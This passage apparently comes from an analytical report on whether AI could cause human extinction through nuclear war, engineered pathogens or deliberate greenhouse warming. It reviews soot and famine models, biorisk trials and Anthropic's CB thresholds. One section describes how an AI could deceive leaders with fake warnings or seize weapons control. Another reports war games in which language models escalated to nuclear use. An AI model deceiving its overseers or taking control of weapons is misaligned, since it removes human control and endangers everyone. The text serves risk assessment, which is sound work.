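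The most widely cited estimates of famine come from Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production*. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, and used the resulting weather to simulate crops and fisheries around the world. The smaller amounts represented wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest a war between the United States and Russia. Three of the six cases show the range:

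| Warheads | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | Famine deaths by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest war, farms and fisheries produce about 90% fewer calories after three to four years. The famine figures assume that international trade stops, that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country gives as many people as it can just enough food to survive while everyone else gets none. Xia and colleagues used the 2010 population of a little under 7 billion, so more than a billion people would still be alive at the end of the second year.

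Some of the assumptions may overstate the famine, because farmers could switch to crops that tolerate cold. Others understate it by leaving out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and damage from ultraviolet light. The count also stops after two years, though the cold would last longer.

Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), most of them at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, dispute the amount of soot. Earlier studies had assumed that a war with 100 warheads of 15 kilotons would put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Reisner's team simulated the fires from such a war and calculated that they would make about 3.7 million tonnes, but that only about 0.2 million would rise above 12 kilometres. Rain would soon remove the rest, so the effect on the climate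 would be slight.

Robock, Toon and Bardeen replied in 2019 that the simulated area, based on a suburb of Atlanta, contained far too little fuel. They argued that a dense South Asian city could feed a firestorm, a fire so intense that it draws in air from all sides and sends smoke much higher. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much fuel a city contains and how it burns. Experiments cannot easily settle this because researchers cannot run them at the scale of a modern city.

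Reisner's team modelled only a regional war, so their result does not transfer directly to a war between superpowers. But if the estimate of 150 million tonnes were too high by the same factor of 25, such a war would produce 6 million tonnes of soot. That is slightly more than in the smallest war Xia's team modelled, which led to 255 million famine deaths. The dispute could therefore change the estimated death toll of a large war by billions. It matters much less for extinction, because more than a billion people survive even under the higher estimate.

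In 2021, the US Congress authorised an independent review of these effects. Its mandate covered everything from small regional exchanges to large wars between major powers (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) traces the consequences from the explosions through fires and climate to ecosystems and society. The committee found the greatest uncertainty at the start of this chain, about the fires and their emissions, and at the end, about how ecosystems and people would respond. It also found that uncertainty accumulates along the whole chain.

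The committee recommended projects in which different teams run their models on the same cases to see why their results differ. It also excluded radioactive fallout from the assessment, as the National Academies acknowledge. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that the panel wanted less focus on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. That makes sense for a government planning for the wars it thinks most likely, but someone studying extinction needs the extreme cases because only they could plausibly kill everyone.

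### The comparison with the asteroid

To support his verdict, Vermeer says that even if an AI detonated weapons over the most fuel-dense places on Earth, it would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs 66 million years ago.

The soot figures support him. *On transient climate change at the Cretaceous–Paleogene boundary* (Bardeen, Garcia and colleagues, 2017) modelled the climate after that impact with 15,000 million tonnes of soot, an amount earlier researchers had estimated from the layer of soot in rocks. That is 100 times the soot in Xia's largest war scenario. If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, 12,187 warheads would produce about 415 million tonnes, a thirty-sixth of the asteroid's total. The actual amount would probably be lower, because attackers would run out of large cities and additional warheads would fall on places with less to burn.

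In the asteroid simulation, so little sunlight reached the ground that photosynthesis was impossible for more than a year, and the land cooled by as much as 28°C. In the simulations of nuclear war, harvests shrank drastically, but plants still grew in some places. Boyd and Wilson's finding that Australia could feed its population even with 150 million tonnes of soot depends on plants still being able to grow.

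However, producing less soot than the asteroid doesn't guarantee that people would survive. The impact killed all the dinosaurs except the ancestors of birds, but some mammals, crocodiles and many other animals survived. Humans might be more vulnerable than those survivors because they need a lot of food, or less vulnerable because they can store food, make clothes and plan. Nobody knows how much soot between 150 million and 15,000 million tonnes would kill everyone.

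The asteroid may have done most of its damage through fine rock dust rather than soot. Senel, Kaskes and colleagues (2023) argue in *Chicxulub impact winter sustained by fine silicate dust* that the dust shut down photosynthesis for almost two years. If dust did most of the damage, we can infer less from the asteroid about how dangerous a given amount of soot would be.

A large nuclear war would also damage the ozone layer. *Extreme Ozone Loss Following Nuclear War* (Bardeen, Kinnison and colleagues, 2021) calculated that 150 million tonnes of soot would destroy up to 75% of the world's ozone and that the loss would last about 15 years. The soot would block ultraviolet light at first, but as it cleared, people and crops would be exposed to extreme levels of it, including in the Southern Hemisphere, where the best refuges are. The food calculations for those refuges leave this out, so they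 are probably too optimistic.

Even so, RAND's judgement that some people would survive looks sound for today's arsenals. For it to be wrong, the additional harms would have to reduce a population of about a billion to a few thousand, in countries that the war may never have hit directly. None of the models predicts anything close to that. It is less certain whether the survivors would recover. The Lancet Commission, a panel convened by the medical journal, classified nuclear war differently in October 2026.

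### Three ways AI could contribute

RAND's team looked at three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could deliberately put AI into its chain of nuclear decisions. An AI system could deceive the people who make those decisions. Or, in a future where safeguards had become weak, an AI system could gain control of the weapons without authorisation.

All nuclear-armed states keep the details of their command systems secret, so outsiders know little about how much those systems use AI. Kristensen and Korda say that AI clearly contributes to many of them already, but that analysts assume it mostly does supporting work, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, running training simulators and routinely monitoring forces. Waslekar (2025), in *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*, acknowledges that the five biggest nuclear powers say they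 keep AI out of their launch systems, but calls this misleading because they use it to detect threats and select targets. Kristensen and Korda suggest that AI is probably not used for targeting, and the secrecy makes it hard to tell who is right.

An AI system could raise the risk of nuclear war even without the authority to launch weapons. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. If an AI system had presented the same warning as a confident assessment, backed by other data it had misread, Petrov might have found it harder to doubt. Whether he could check its reasoning would depend partly on how the system worked. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that a system built from fixed rules gives the same answer each time for the same reasons, whereas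 a neural network finds patterns in data in ways that people struggle to understand.

AI could also make war more likely without being part of the command system. Deterrence works partly because each side expects to have enough weapons left after an attack to strike back. Experts at RAND workshops in 2017 worried that AI would make hidden weapons easier to find (Government Executive, 2018). A country that feared losing its weapons in a first strike might build more of them, keep more on alert or decide to launch early. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke describe six ways in which AI systems used in, around or against nuclear forces could raise the risk of escalation.

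### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several researchers have tested how language models, the systems behind chatbots, behave when they play national leaders. The most detailed study is *AI Arms and Influence* by Payne (2026) of King's College London. He had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games, which lasted 329 turns in total. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself.

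On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side that had chosen it.

In 95% of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. All-out war was much rarer. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level.

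| Model | Tactical use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Those last figures amount to three cases, one for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions both times, but the game's accident rule raised them to the maximum. Real accidents could also turn a limited strike into something larger.

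Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one. Opponents rarely backed down under nuclear threat, de-escalating only 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action.

GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios. Still, a developer who had tested the model only in open-ended games would have judged it far more restrained than it was in games with deadlines.

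Press coverage made the results sound more general than they are. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a New York Post headline that called the models more willing than people to start a nuclear war. Payne's game had no human players, so his results can't support that comparison. An earlier study that he cites provides better evidence. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario's description strongly affected the models' behavior.

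A war game also can't show how often a real government would follow a model's advice, or whether a model would act the same way if it believed the weapons were real. Payne's instructions described some leaders as willing to take risks and told some that their opportunity might not come again, and every game in his study ended with a winner. A model that treats the exercise as a game to win may escalate for that reason alone. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions. His results are a good reason not to use such models for crisis advice until researchers understand them better, but they don't provide a probability of war.

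### Safeguards and deception

One argument for relying on existing safeguards is that governments generally keep nuclear command systems apart from public networks, and a launch needs people to give and carry out an order. An AI system that took over ordinary computers would therefore still be unable to fire a missile. Political commitments add another barrier. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 American defence act that calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and a late-2024 agreement between the Chinese and American presidents, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, that AI should never have the authority to launch.

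AI Frontiers makes a stronger argument from self-interest. Political leaders who wouldn't let a machine choose a judge are very unlikely to let one make the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less likely to share their power. Armed forces also have little need for AI in this role, since their nuclear plans mostly concern large targets chosen long ago. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces found none about nuclear decisions.

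For these reasons, governments are unlikely to hand over launch authority soon. But an AI system doesn't need access to the weapons if it can persuade the people who have access to launch them. RAND's team distinguished "soft" disinformation, such as messages that convince leaders an enemy is about to attack, from "hard" disinformation, such as false technical data or sensor signals. The hard kind would require tampering with the data that warning centres receive. The soft kind could reach a leader through the news, social media or a trusted adviser. According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and shared them online.

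A fake image is unlikely to trigger a launch on its own, because warning centres compare evidence from different kinds of sensors, such as satellites that detect a rocket's heat and radars that track its path, which could contradict a false story. This protection weakens when there is less time to check. AI Frontiers puts the traditional window for verifying an attack and deciding on a response at 15 to 30 minutes, and says that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could reduce it to less than ten. A group of Nobel laureates quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* has therefore asked nuclear-armed states to lengthen decision times and to require at least two people for any decision to use nuclear weapons. Human authorisation protects against a faulty machine, but not against a leader who has been deceived into giving a valid launch order.

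### What AI can and cannot change

These routes mostly affect *c*, the probability that a catastrophe begins. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance of at least one war in a century is then 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If AI doubled the annual chance to 2%, the chance over a century would rise to 87%. That would be terrible, with hundreds of millions or billions of lives at stake, but it would multiply the risk of extinction from nuclear war by only about 1.4, because *e*, the probability that a nuclear war kills everyone, would stay the same.

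AI might also make a war larger by drawing in more countries or keeping leaders from stopping it. An AI that controlled launches could fire more weapons than any government would choose to, and aim them differently. The damage would still be limited by the number of existing warheads and the cities that can burn, and the AI would probably destroy much of the power supply it ran on. It would need some other means to kill the survivors.

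The limit on *e* therefore depends on the size of the arsenals, which governments can change. If each warhead produced as much soot as in Xia's largest war, the 70,000 warheads of the 1980s would have produced about 2,400 million tonnes, a sixth of what the asteroid produced. That is worryingly close, given how little anyone knows about the effects of soot amounts between that war's and the asteroid's. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, which would limit the damage whether a person, an accident or an AI started the war.

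## Engineered pathogens

The number of warheads limits the damage nuclear weapons can do, but a pathogen multiplies in the people it infects, so a small outbreak can grow into a pandemic. Nobody can therefore calculate the maximum death toll from the size of a stockpile. Deaths are limited because people differ in their resistance, live in different places and change their behaviour when others fall ill.

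### Why past plagues left survivors

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population in the fourteenth century. *Extinction of the human species* puts the toll of the 1918 influenza at 1 to 5% of the world's population. It also cites an estimate that diseases brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. Few large populations have suffered worse, yet the survivors' descendants still live across both continents.

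An epidemic usually ends before it has infected everyone. Epidemiologists measure how contagious a disease is by *R*₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. As the disease spreads, infected people meet fewer and fewer others who can still catch it. In the simplest model, the share of people who never catch it, *s*, satisfies

*s* = exp(−*R*₀ × (1 − *s*))

where exp is the exponential function. If *R*₀ is 2, about 20% of people escape infection, or 1.7 billion worldwide. If it is 3, about 6% escape, or 490 million, and if it is 5, about 0.7%, or 58 million. The share shrinks quickly as *R*₀ rises, so this effect alone would not protect the species from an extremely contagious disease. But the model also assumes that everyone is equally susceptible, that anyone is as likely to meet a stranger on another continent as a neighbour, and that nobody reacts to the deaths.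 Real populations do better on all of these counts.

People's immune systems vary, partly because of their genes and past infections. About 1% of people of northern European descent have two copies of a gene variant that protects them from most strains of HIV. Because of such differences, some people could survive even if a disease infected everyone on Earth, but they would be scattered at random and might be too few to sustain a population.

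Isolation protected whole communities in 1918. The governor of American Samoa turned ships away and the territory recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. Other communities can change their behaviour once they know about the danger. With an *R*₀ of 3, an epidemic stops growing when people cut their contacts by two thirds, because each case then infects only one other person on average. People will probably be more willing to do this if the disease is deadlier.

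A more contested protection is the supposed trade-off between lethality and spread. In a simple model,

*R*₀ = *b* / (*d* + *r*)

where *b* is the number of people an infected person infects each day, *d* the daily rate at which infected people die, and *r* the rate at which they recover. If *b* is 0.3, *r* is 0.1 and nobody dies, *R*₀ is 3. If infected people also die at a rate of 0.2 a day, *R*₀ falls to 1, because they have less time to infect others. The classic case is myxoma virus, which scientists released in Australia in 1950 to control rabbits. It killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected at first, but within a few years milder strains had largely replaced the original one.

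However, the trade-off is only a tendency. Even the milder strains of myxoma killed most infected rabbits. Untreated HIV kills nearly everyone it infects, but so slowly that it still spread around the world. Evolution towards mildness also takes time, so it doesn't protect the first people to fall ill. And an engineered organism would not have to start with the balance that natural selection favours.

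Together, these protections seem strong enough to stop a natural disease from causing human extinction by itself. *Extinction of the human species* considers it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main cause of extinction, and its author knows of no credible work that presents a plausible pathway. The disease would have to infect nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. The paper considers it more plausible that a pandemic would contribute to extinction along with other causes.

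### Disease as a cause of extinction in animals

Biologists have recorded a few cases of disease wiping out other species. According to the same review, infectious disease contributed to 31 of the 833 plant and animal extinctions (3.7%) known to have occurred between 1500 and 2008. This is probably an undercount, because a disease is hard to identify after the species has died out.

On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, two native species of rat disappeared within about a decade of black rats arriving in 1899. Researchers later tested museum specimens of the native rats and found genetic traces of a parasite common in black rats, but only in specimens collected after the black rats arrived. This strongly suggests that disease killed the native rats, but nobody can now test how deadly the parasite was. A clearer case is a Polynesian snail whose last known members died of an infection in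 London Zoo, although other causes had already eliminated the species in the wild.

The worst known wildlife disease is caused by a skin fungus that people spread around the world through the amphibian trade. Biologists link it to the extinction of more than 70 species and serious declines in about 500. It appears to have caused more extinctions than an earlier count attributed to all diseases combined.

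The fungus matters to the argument because it is an exception to simple models, in which a disease dies out before its host does. As the hosts die, the survivors meet less often, until each infected animal infects fewer than one other on average. Amphibians lacked this protection because the fungus also lives in species that tolerate it and survives for a time in water. The most vulnerable species can therefore keep catching it after becoming rare.

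Humans are not much like the animal species that have typically been lost to disease, many of which lived on a single island or were already declining. There are billions of us, spread across every continent, and we can work out what is making us ill and avoid it. The animal record is more relevant to the aftermath of a catastrophe, when the few survivors might face hunger and disease together.

### RAND's open verdict

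RAND's team reached a less definite conclusion about pathogens than about nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote, as quoted in The Sociable, that they were "not able to determine whether this scenario presents a likely extinction risk for humanity" and that they "cannot rule out the possibility".

According to the team, an AI system would have to acquire, design, process, weaponise and deploy pathogens to start the pandemic. It would then have to reach isolated groups and kill the communities that survived the disease.

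Vermeer writes in Scientific American that his team thought nearly 100% lethality was probably achievable and that AI could ensure rapid global spread. He therefore concedes much of the case that a pathogen could cause extinction. The main remaining obstacle is that some communities would "inevitably isolate themselves."

Isolation can protect a community even if it is imperfect and temporary. If each isolated community had a 1% chance each month of letting the disease in, about 55% would still be free of it after five years (0.99^60 ≈ 0.55). If the disease lived only in humans, the danger would decline as fewer infected people remained to carry it. But a disease that could survive in animals or the environment would remain a threat for longer, and communities that depend on deliveries of food or medicine may have to let people in before the danger has passed.

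An AI pursuing extinction would need human helpers or very capable robots to overcome this obstacle in a collapsing world. A group of people would also have trouble, since its members could catch the disease. RAND's uncertainty seems reasonable because its researchers could identify the obstacles but could not determine whether a future system could overcome them.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

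The strongest published case for an extreme biological danger concerns mirror bacteria, which don't exist yet. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things use mostly one form of each, with "right-handed" DNA and proteins built from "left-handed" amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed.

In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) called for a broad discussion of the risks. The group behind it had 38 members, including two Nobel laureates, and argued against pursuing mirror life at all, according to Stanford University (2024). Some members had spent years working towards it. One of them, Kate Adamala, told Scientific American that the remaining steps towards mirror life did not depend on breakthroughs that might never happen (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be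 Disastrous, Scientists Warn*).

They are concerned because biology depends heavily on the shape of molecules. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by this shape, so they might respond poorly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it, and most medicines would probably not work against it. If it could find enough nutrients, it might spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants.

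This would weaken several of the protections that ended past plagues. Differences between people's immune systems would help less if the whole immune system worked badly against the pathogen. Isolation would also help less against one that lived in the environment and could damage crops, because it could spread without infected travellers. Sealed refuges that grow their own food might still work, but hardly any exist.

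No one has observed a mirror organism, so the warning relies on inference from experiments with mirror molecules and from general principles. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that a mirror bacterium would be at an initial disadvantage because it could use fewer of the available nutrients. According to KZ24's Russian-language news article *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers said the reversed structure might help a bacterium avoid the immune system but also interfere with some of the ways bacteria infect cells. Extinction is not an established consequence, but the scientists don't need certainty to argue against building something they might be unable to remove.

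Two members of the group write in Think Global Health that somebody could build mirror bacteria within the next 10 to 30 years. In June 2025, scientists meeting at the Pasteur Institute in Paris called for international action to prevent this. Euro2day's Greek-language article *Βακτήρια-καθρέφτες απειλούν να εξαφανίσουν τη ζωή στη Γη* reports that the Stanford microbiologist David Relman spoke at the meeting of an extreme and "potentially existential" threat.

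The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) prohibits federal funding for the research it considers most dangerous, and Clemson University points out that its definition explicitly includes creating mirror organisms. The policy should take effect in mid-November 2026. Some specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the policy's wider restrictions on research will leave the country less prepared for natural outbreaks. For mirror organisms, a more obvious weakness is that a funding rule can't stop laboratories that don't seek US federal funding.

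RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) proposes a strategy to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. It rejects the usual approach of watching a technology and dealing with harms as they appear, because it might be impossible to contain even the first mirror organism. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* reports that the strategy depends on cooperation with rival scientific powers, especially China, and on openness, since the researchers think secrecy would be impractical and destabilising. The strategy does not require banning individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and could be useful as drugs.

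### Thorstad's challenge

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people who warn of extinction from biological threats have not provided the evidence for it. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) criticises Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century at 1 in 30. Ord points to past plagues, laboratory accidents, state weapons programmes and wider access to biotechnology. Thorstad accepts that such facts can support concern about serious outbreaks, but argues that Ord doesn't supply the further arguments needed to justify so high a risk of existential catastrophe.

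In an interview that Thorstad quotes, Ord argues that as biotechnology spreads, the pool of people able to use it could become thousands or millions of times larger, making it more likely to include someone who wants to cause a worldwide catastrophe. For example, if one capable person in ten million had that wish, increasing the pool from 1,000 people to a million would raise the expected number of such people from 0.0001 to 0.1.

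That is a good reason to expect more attempts, but it doesn't show that any would succeed. The motive may also be even rarer than it sounds. *Extinction of the human species* gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to weaponise anthrax and carried out deadly attacks with nerve agents. Even that group wanted its own several thousand members to survive.

Thorstad says that experts are widely sceptical of estimates as high as Ord's, and cites health researchers at King's College London, an expert panel that one of them convened, and a paper by David Sarpong and colleagues. One reader objected that this was too little evidence for a claim about most experts. That seems fair, although it doesn't make Ord's estimate any better supported. Another reader thought that evidence such as trends in laboratory accidents could still inform the estimate, but found the step from Ord's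 evidence to about 3% ad hoc and opaque.

A more difficult reply is that some of the evidence may be secret for good reason, since anyone who knew how a pathogen could kill everyone should not publish it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that a 2022 forecasting tournament moved its questions about engineered-pathogen catastrophes out of the main contest and into a separate survey because of this concern. So we can infer less from a lack of published evidence here than in most sciences. But outsiders can't check a secret argument, and people who are wrong can also appeal to secrecy.

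A year after Thorstad's post, the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria partly answered him. Before anyone had built the organism, they published a 299-page technical report explaining why the danger might be so large, which gives critics specific claims to examine. The report doesn't justify Ord's estimate, however, because the technology it describes may be decades away and may never exist if governments heed the warning.

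### Testing whether AI helps beginners

Many AI models do well on written tests of biological knowledge, sometimes better than experts. It is less clear whether they help people in a laboratory, where success also depends on manual skill and noticing when something has gone wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question so far.

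The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on standard tasks chosen to represent the skills needed for laboratory work with viruses. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

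The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, completing a core set of tasks. Four of its 77 members (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6.

Too few people succeeded for a trial of this size to support a stronger conclusion. When planning it, the researchers had assumed success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have detected the effect only 36% of the time.

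Other results suggested a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few participants finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

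The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was not larger. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The models also gave wrong answers that beginners struggled to recognise. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where the team could check this.

The trial was in some ways easier than what a dangerous group would face, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they also had only four hours of training in using AI and couldn't ask anyone for help, which made the trial harder. The models are also now old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

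Other researchers are more worried. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that assessments have underestimated the danger from existing models, partly by assuming that people can learn the necessary skills only through practice. The trial somewhat supports that assumption, but it doesn't settle whether the assumption holds for people with more experience. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled biological attack, so all sides are arguing from limited evidence.

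### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. According to its *Transparency Hub*, the company also treats the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities.

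The first judgement is consistent with Hong's trial. Mythos 5.1 is a much newer model, and someone with a basic technical background may be better at spotting the model's mistakes than a complete beginner. A company also has reason to assume a model is dangerous before a trial proves it, because it has to decide on safeguards before release.

The second judgement is harder for outsiders to interpret because Anthropic changed the threshold. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" people develop novel weapons, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant groups significant uplift, so under the old wording it might have had to say that they met the threshold.

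The new wording may describe the danger more precisely, but it could also miss part of it. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. A model might make a team of existing experts much faster without replacing any of them. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind the judgement on Mythos 5.1 and noted that the judgement depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such evaluations can be more realistic than automated tests, but they are difficult to repeat for every model release.

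### From an outbreak to extinction

The trial and the thresholds concern the early steps towards an outbreak, which mainly affect *c*, the probability that a catastrophe begins. They do not measure the risk of extinction. Raising *c* raises that risk, but how much depends on which pathogens become easier to make, because some are more likely than others to kill everyone.

Suppose known pathogens have a 10% chance of causing a global outbreak this century, and such an outbreak has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in extinction. Suppose novel pathogens have only a 0.1% chance of causing a global outbreak, but such an outbreak has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending in extinction. The table shows the effect of AI tripling the chance of one kind of outbreak or the other.

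| Invented case | Chance of a global outbreak | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | about 10% | 11 in 10 million |
| AI triples outbreaks of known pathogens | about 30% | 13 in 10 million |
| AI triples outbreaks of novel pathogens | about 10% | 31 in 10 million |

AI assistance with known pathogens triples the number of disasters but raises the risk of extinction by less than a fifth, whereas assistance with novel pathogens nearly triples the risk of extinction but hardly changes the number of disasters. A government that wants to prevent mass deaths should therefore care a great deal about the CB-1 threshold, even though CB-2 is more relevant to extinction. Even if a model crossed CB-2, that would not show that extinction was feasible, because replacing an expert designer does not by itself help a pathogen reach isolated communities.

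AI could also lower some of these probabilities, for example by helping researchers detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. The American policy of July 2026 sets up a group from several government agencies to monitor developments, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). It does not prohibit funding for biological research that uses AI. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report from August 2026 that calls the risk potentially catastrophic but manageable and proposes nine strategies for reducing it.

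Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance whether or not AI is involved. An earlier warning gives health services more time to contain an outbreak and, if they fail, gives remote communities more time to close their borders before an infected traveller arrives.

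## Deliberate heating of the planet

A remote community can keep out a disease by turning travellers away, but it can't keep out a hotter atmosphere. RAND's team concluded that malicious geoengineering "does present a true extinction threat", as quoted in The Sociable. This was a firmer conclusion than the team reached about nuclear weapons or pathogens, but it applies only to the mass release of very strong greenhouse gases. The team had ruled out ordinary climate change because people would look for new places to live, if necessary at the poles, as Vermeer writes in Scientific American.

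### Why carbon dioxide is a weak weapon

The Earth warms when it absorbs more energy from sunlight than it sends back to space. Radiative forcing is the change that a gas or particle makes to this balance, in watts per square metre (W/m²). A positive forcing warms the surface until the planet gives off enough extra heat to restore the balance. As a rough rule,

Δ*T* = *λ* × *F*

where Δ*T* is the eventual warming, *F* is the forcing, and *λ* is about 0.8°C per W/m². The value of *λ* already includes the usual feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds.

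Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.9 W/m² of forcing and eventually warms the planet by about 3°C, with a plausible range of 2 to 5°C. The second doubling takes twice as much gas as the first but adds no more forcing, because carbon dioxide already absorbs most of the heat at the wavelengths it absorbs most strongly. Adding 6 W/m² to today's forcing would mean nearly tripling the present concentration, which would require more than 6,000 billion tonnes of additional carbon dioxide to stay in the air. Oceans and plants take up roughly half of what people emit, so this would take about three centuries at the current rate of emissions.

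Some industrial gases, mostly fluorine compounds, absorb heat at wavelengths where it would otherwise escape to space. The air contains so little of these gases that each extra tonne still has nearly its full effect. A tonne of the strongest can therefore trap more than 20,000 times as much heat over a century as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

These gases also stay in the atmosphere for a long time. A gas's atmospheric lifetime, *τ*, is the time a single release takes to shrink to about 37% of its original amount, and the share remaining after *t* years is exp(−*t*/*τ*). Methane has a lifetime of about 12 years, so almost none is left after a century. *Artificial Greenhouse Gases as Exoplanet Technosignatures* (Schwieterman, Fauchez and colleagues, 2024) puts the lifetimes of many strong artificial gases at thousands to tens of thousands of years. With a lifetime of 3,000 years, 97% would remain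 after a century. Survivors could not wait for the air to clear, as they could after a nuclear winter.

### How much heat people can survive

People cool themselves mainly by sweating, which works only if the sweat evaporates. Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* explains that when the air is too hot and humid, people overheat and die even if the wind is blowing.

Scientists measure this combination of heat and humidity with the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. Human skin is at about 35°C, so if the wet-bulb temperature stays at that level for several hours, even a healthy person resting in the shade with plenty of water will probably die. The practical limit is lower. In experiments at Pennsylvania State University, young, healthy volunteers doing light activity in humid air began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C.

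Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that some regions would start to exceed the 35°C limit if the world warmed by about 7°C. With 11 to 12°C of warming, those regions would include the places where most people now live. That would be an immense disaster, but many people live elsewhere. People could also remain in a region that exceeded the limit for a few days a year if they had cooled rooms or could go underground.

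Fossils suggest that warming of roughly 10 to 16°C would leave places where a mammal could survive outdoors. The world was about that much warmer 50 million years ago than before industrialisation. Alligators lived on what is now Ellesmere Island in the Canadian Arctic, and early primates lived in North America and Europe. Those animals had far longer to adjust than people would have, and they didn't depend on farms. For humans, hunger might well be a greater danger than the heat itself, since the cooler land near the poles has poor soils and months of darkness.

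### Checking "a few hundred megatons"

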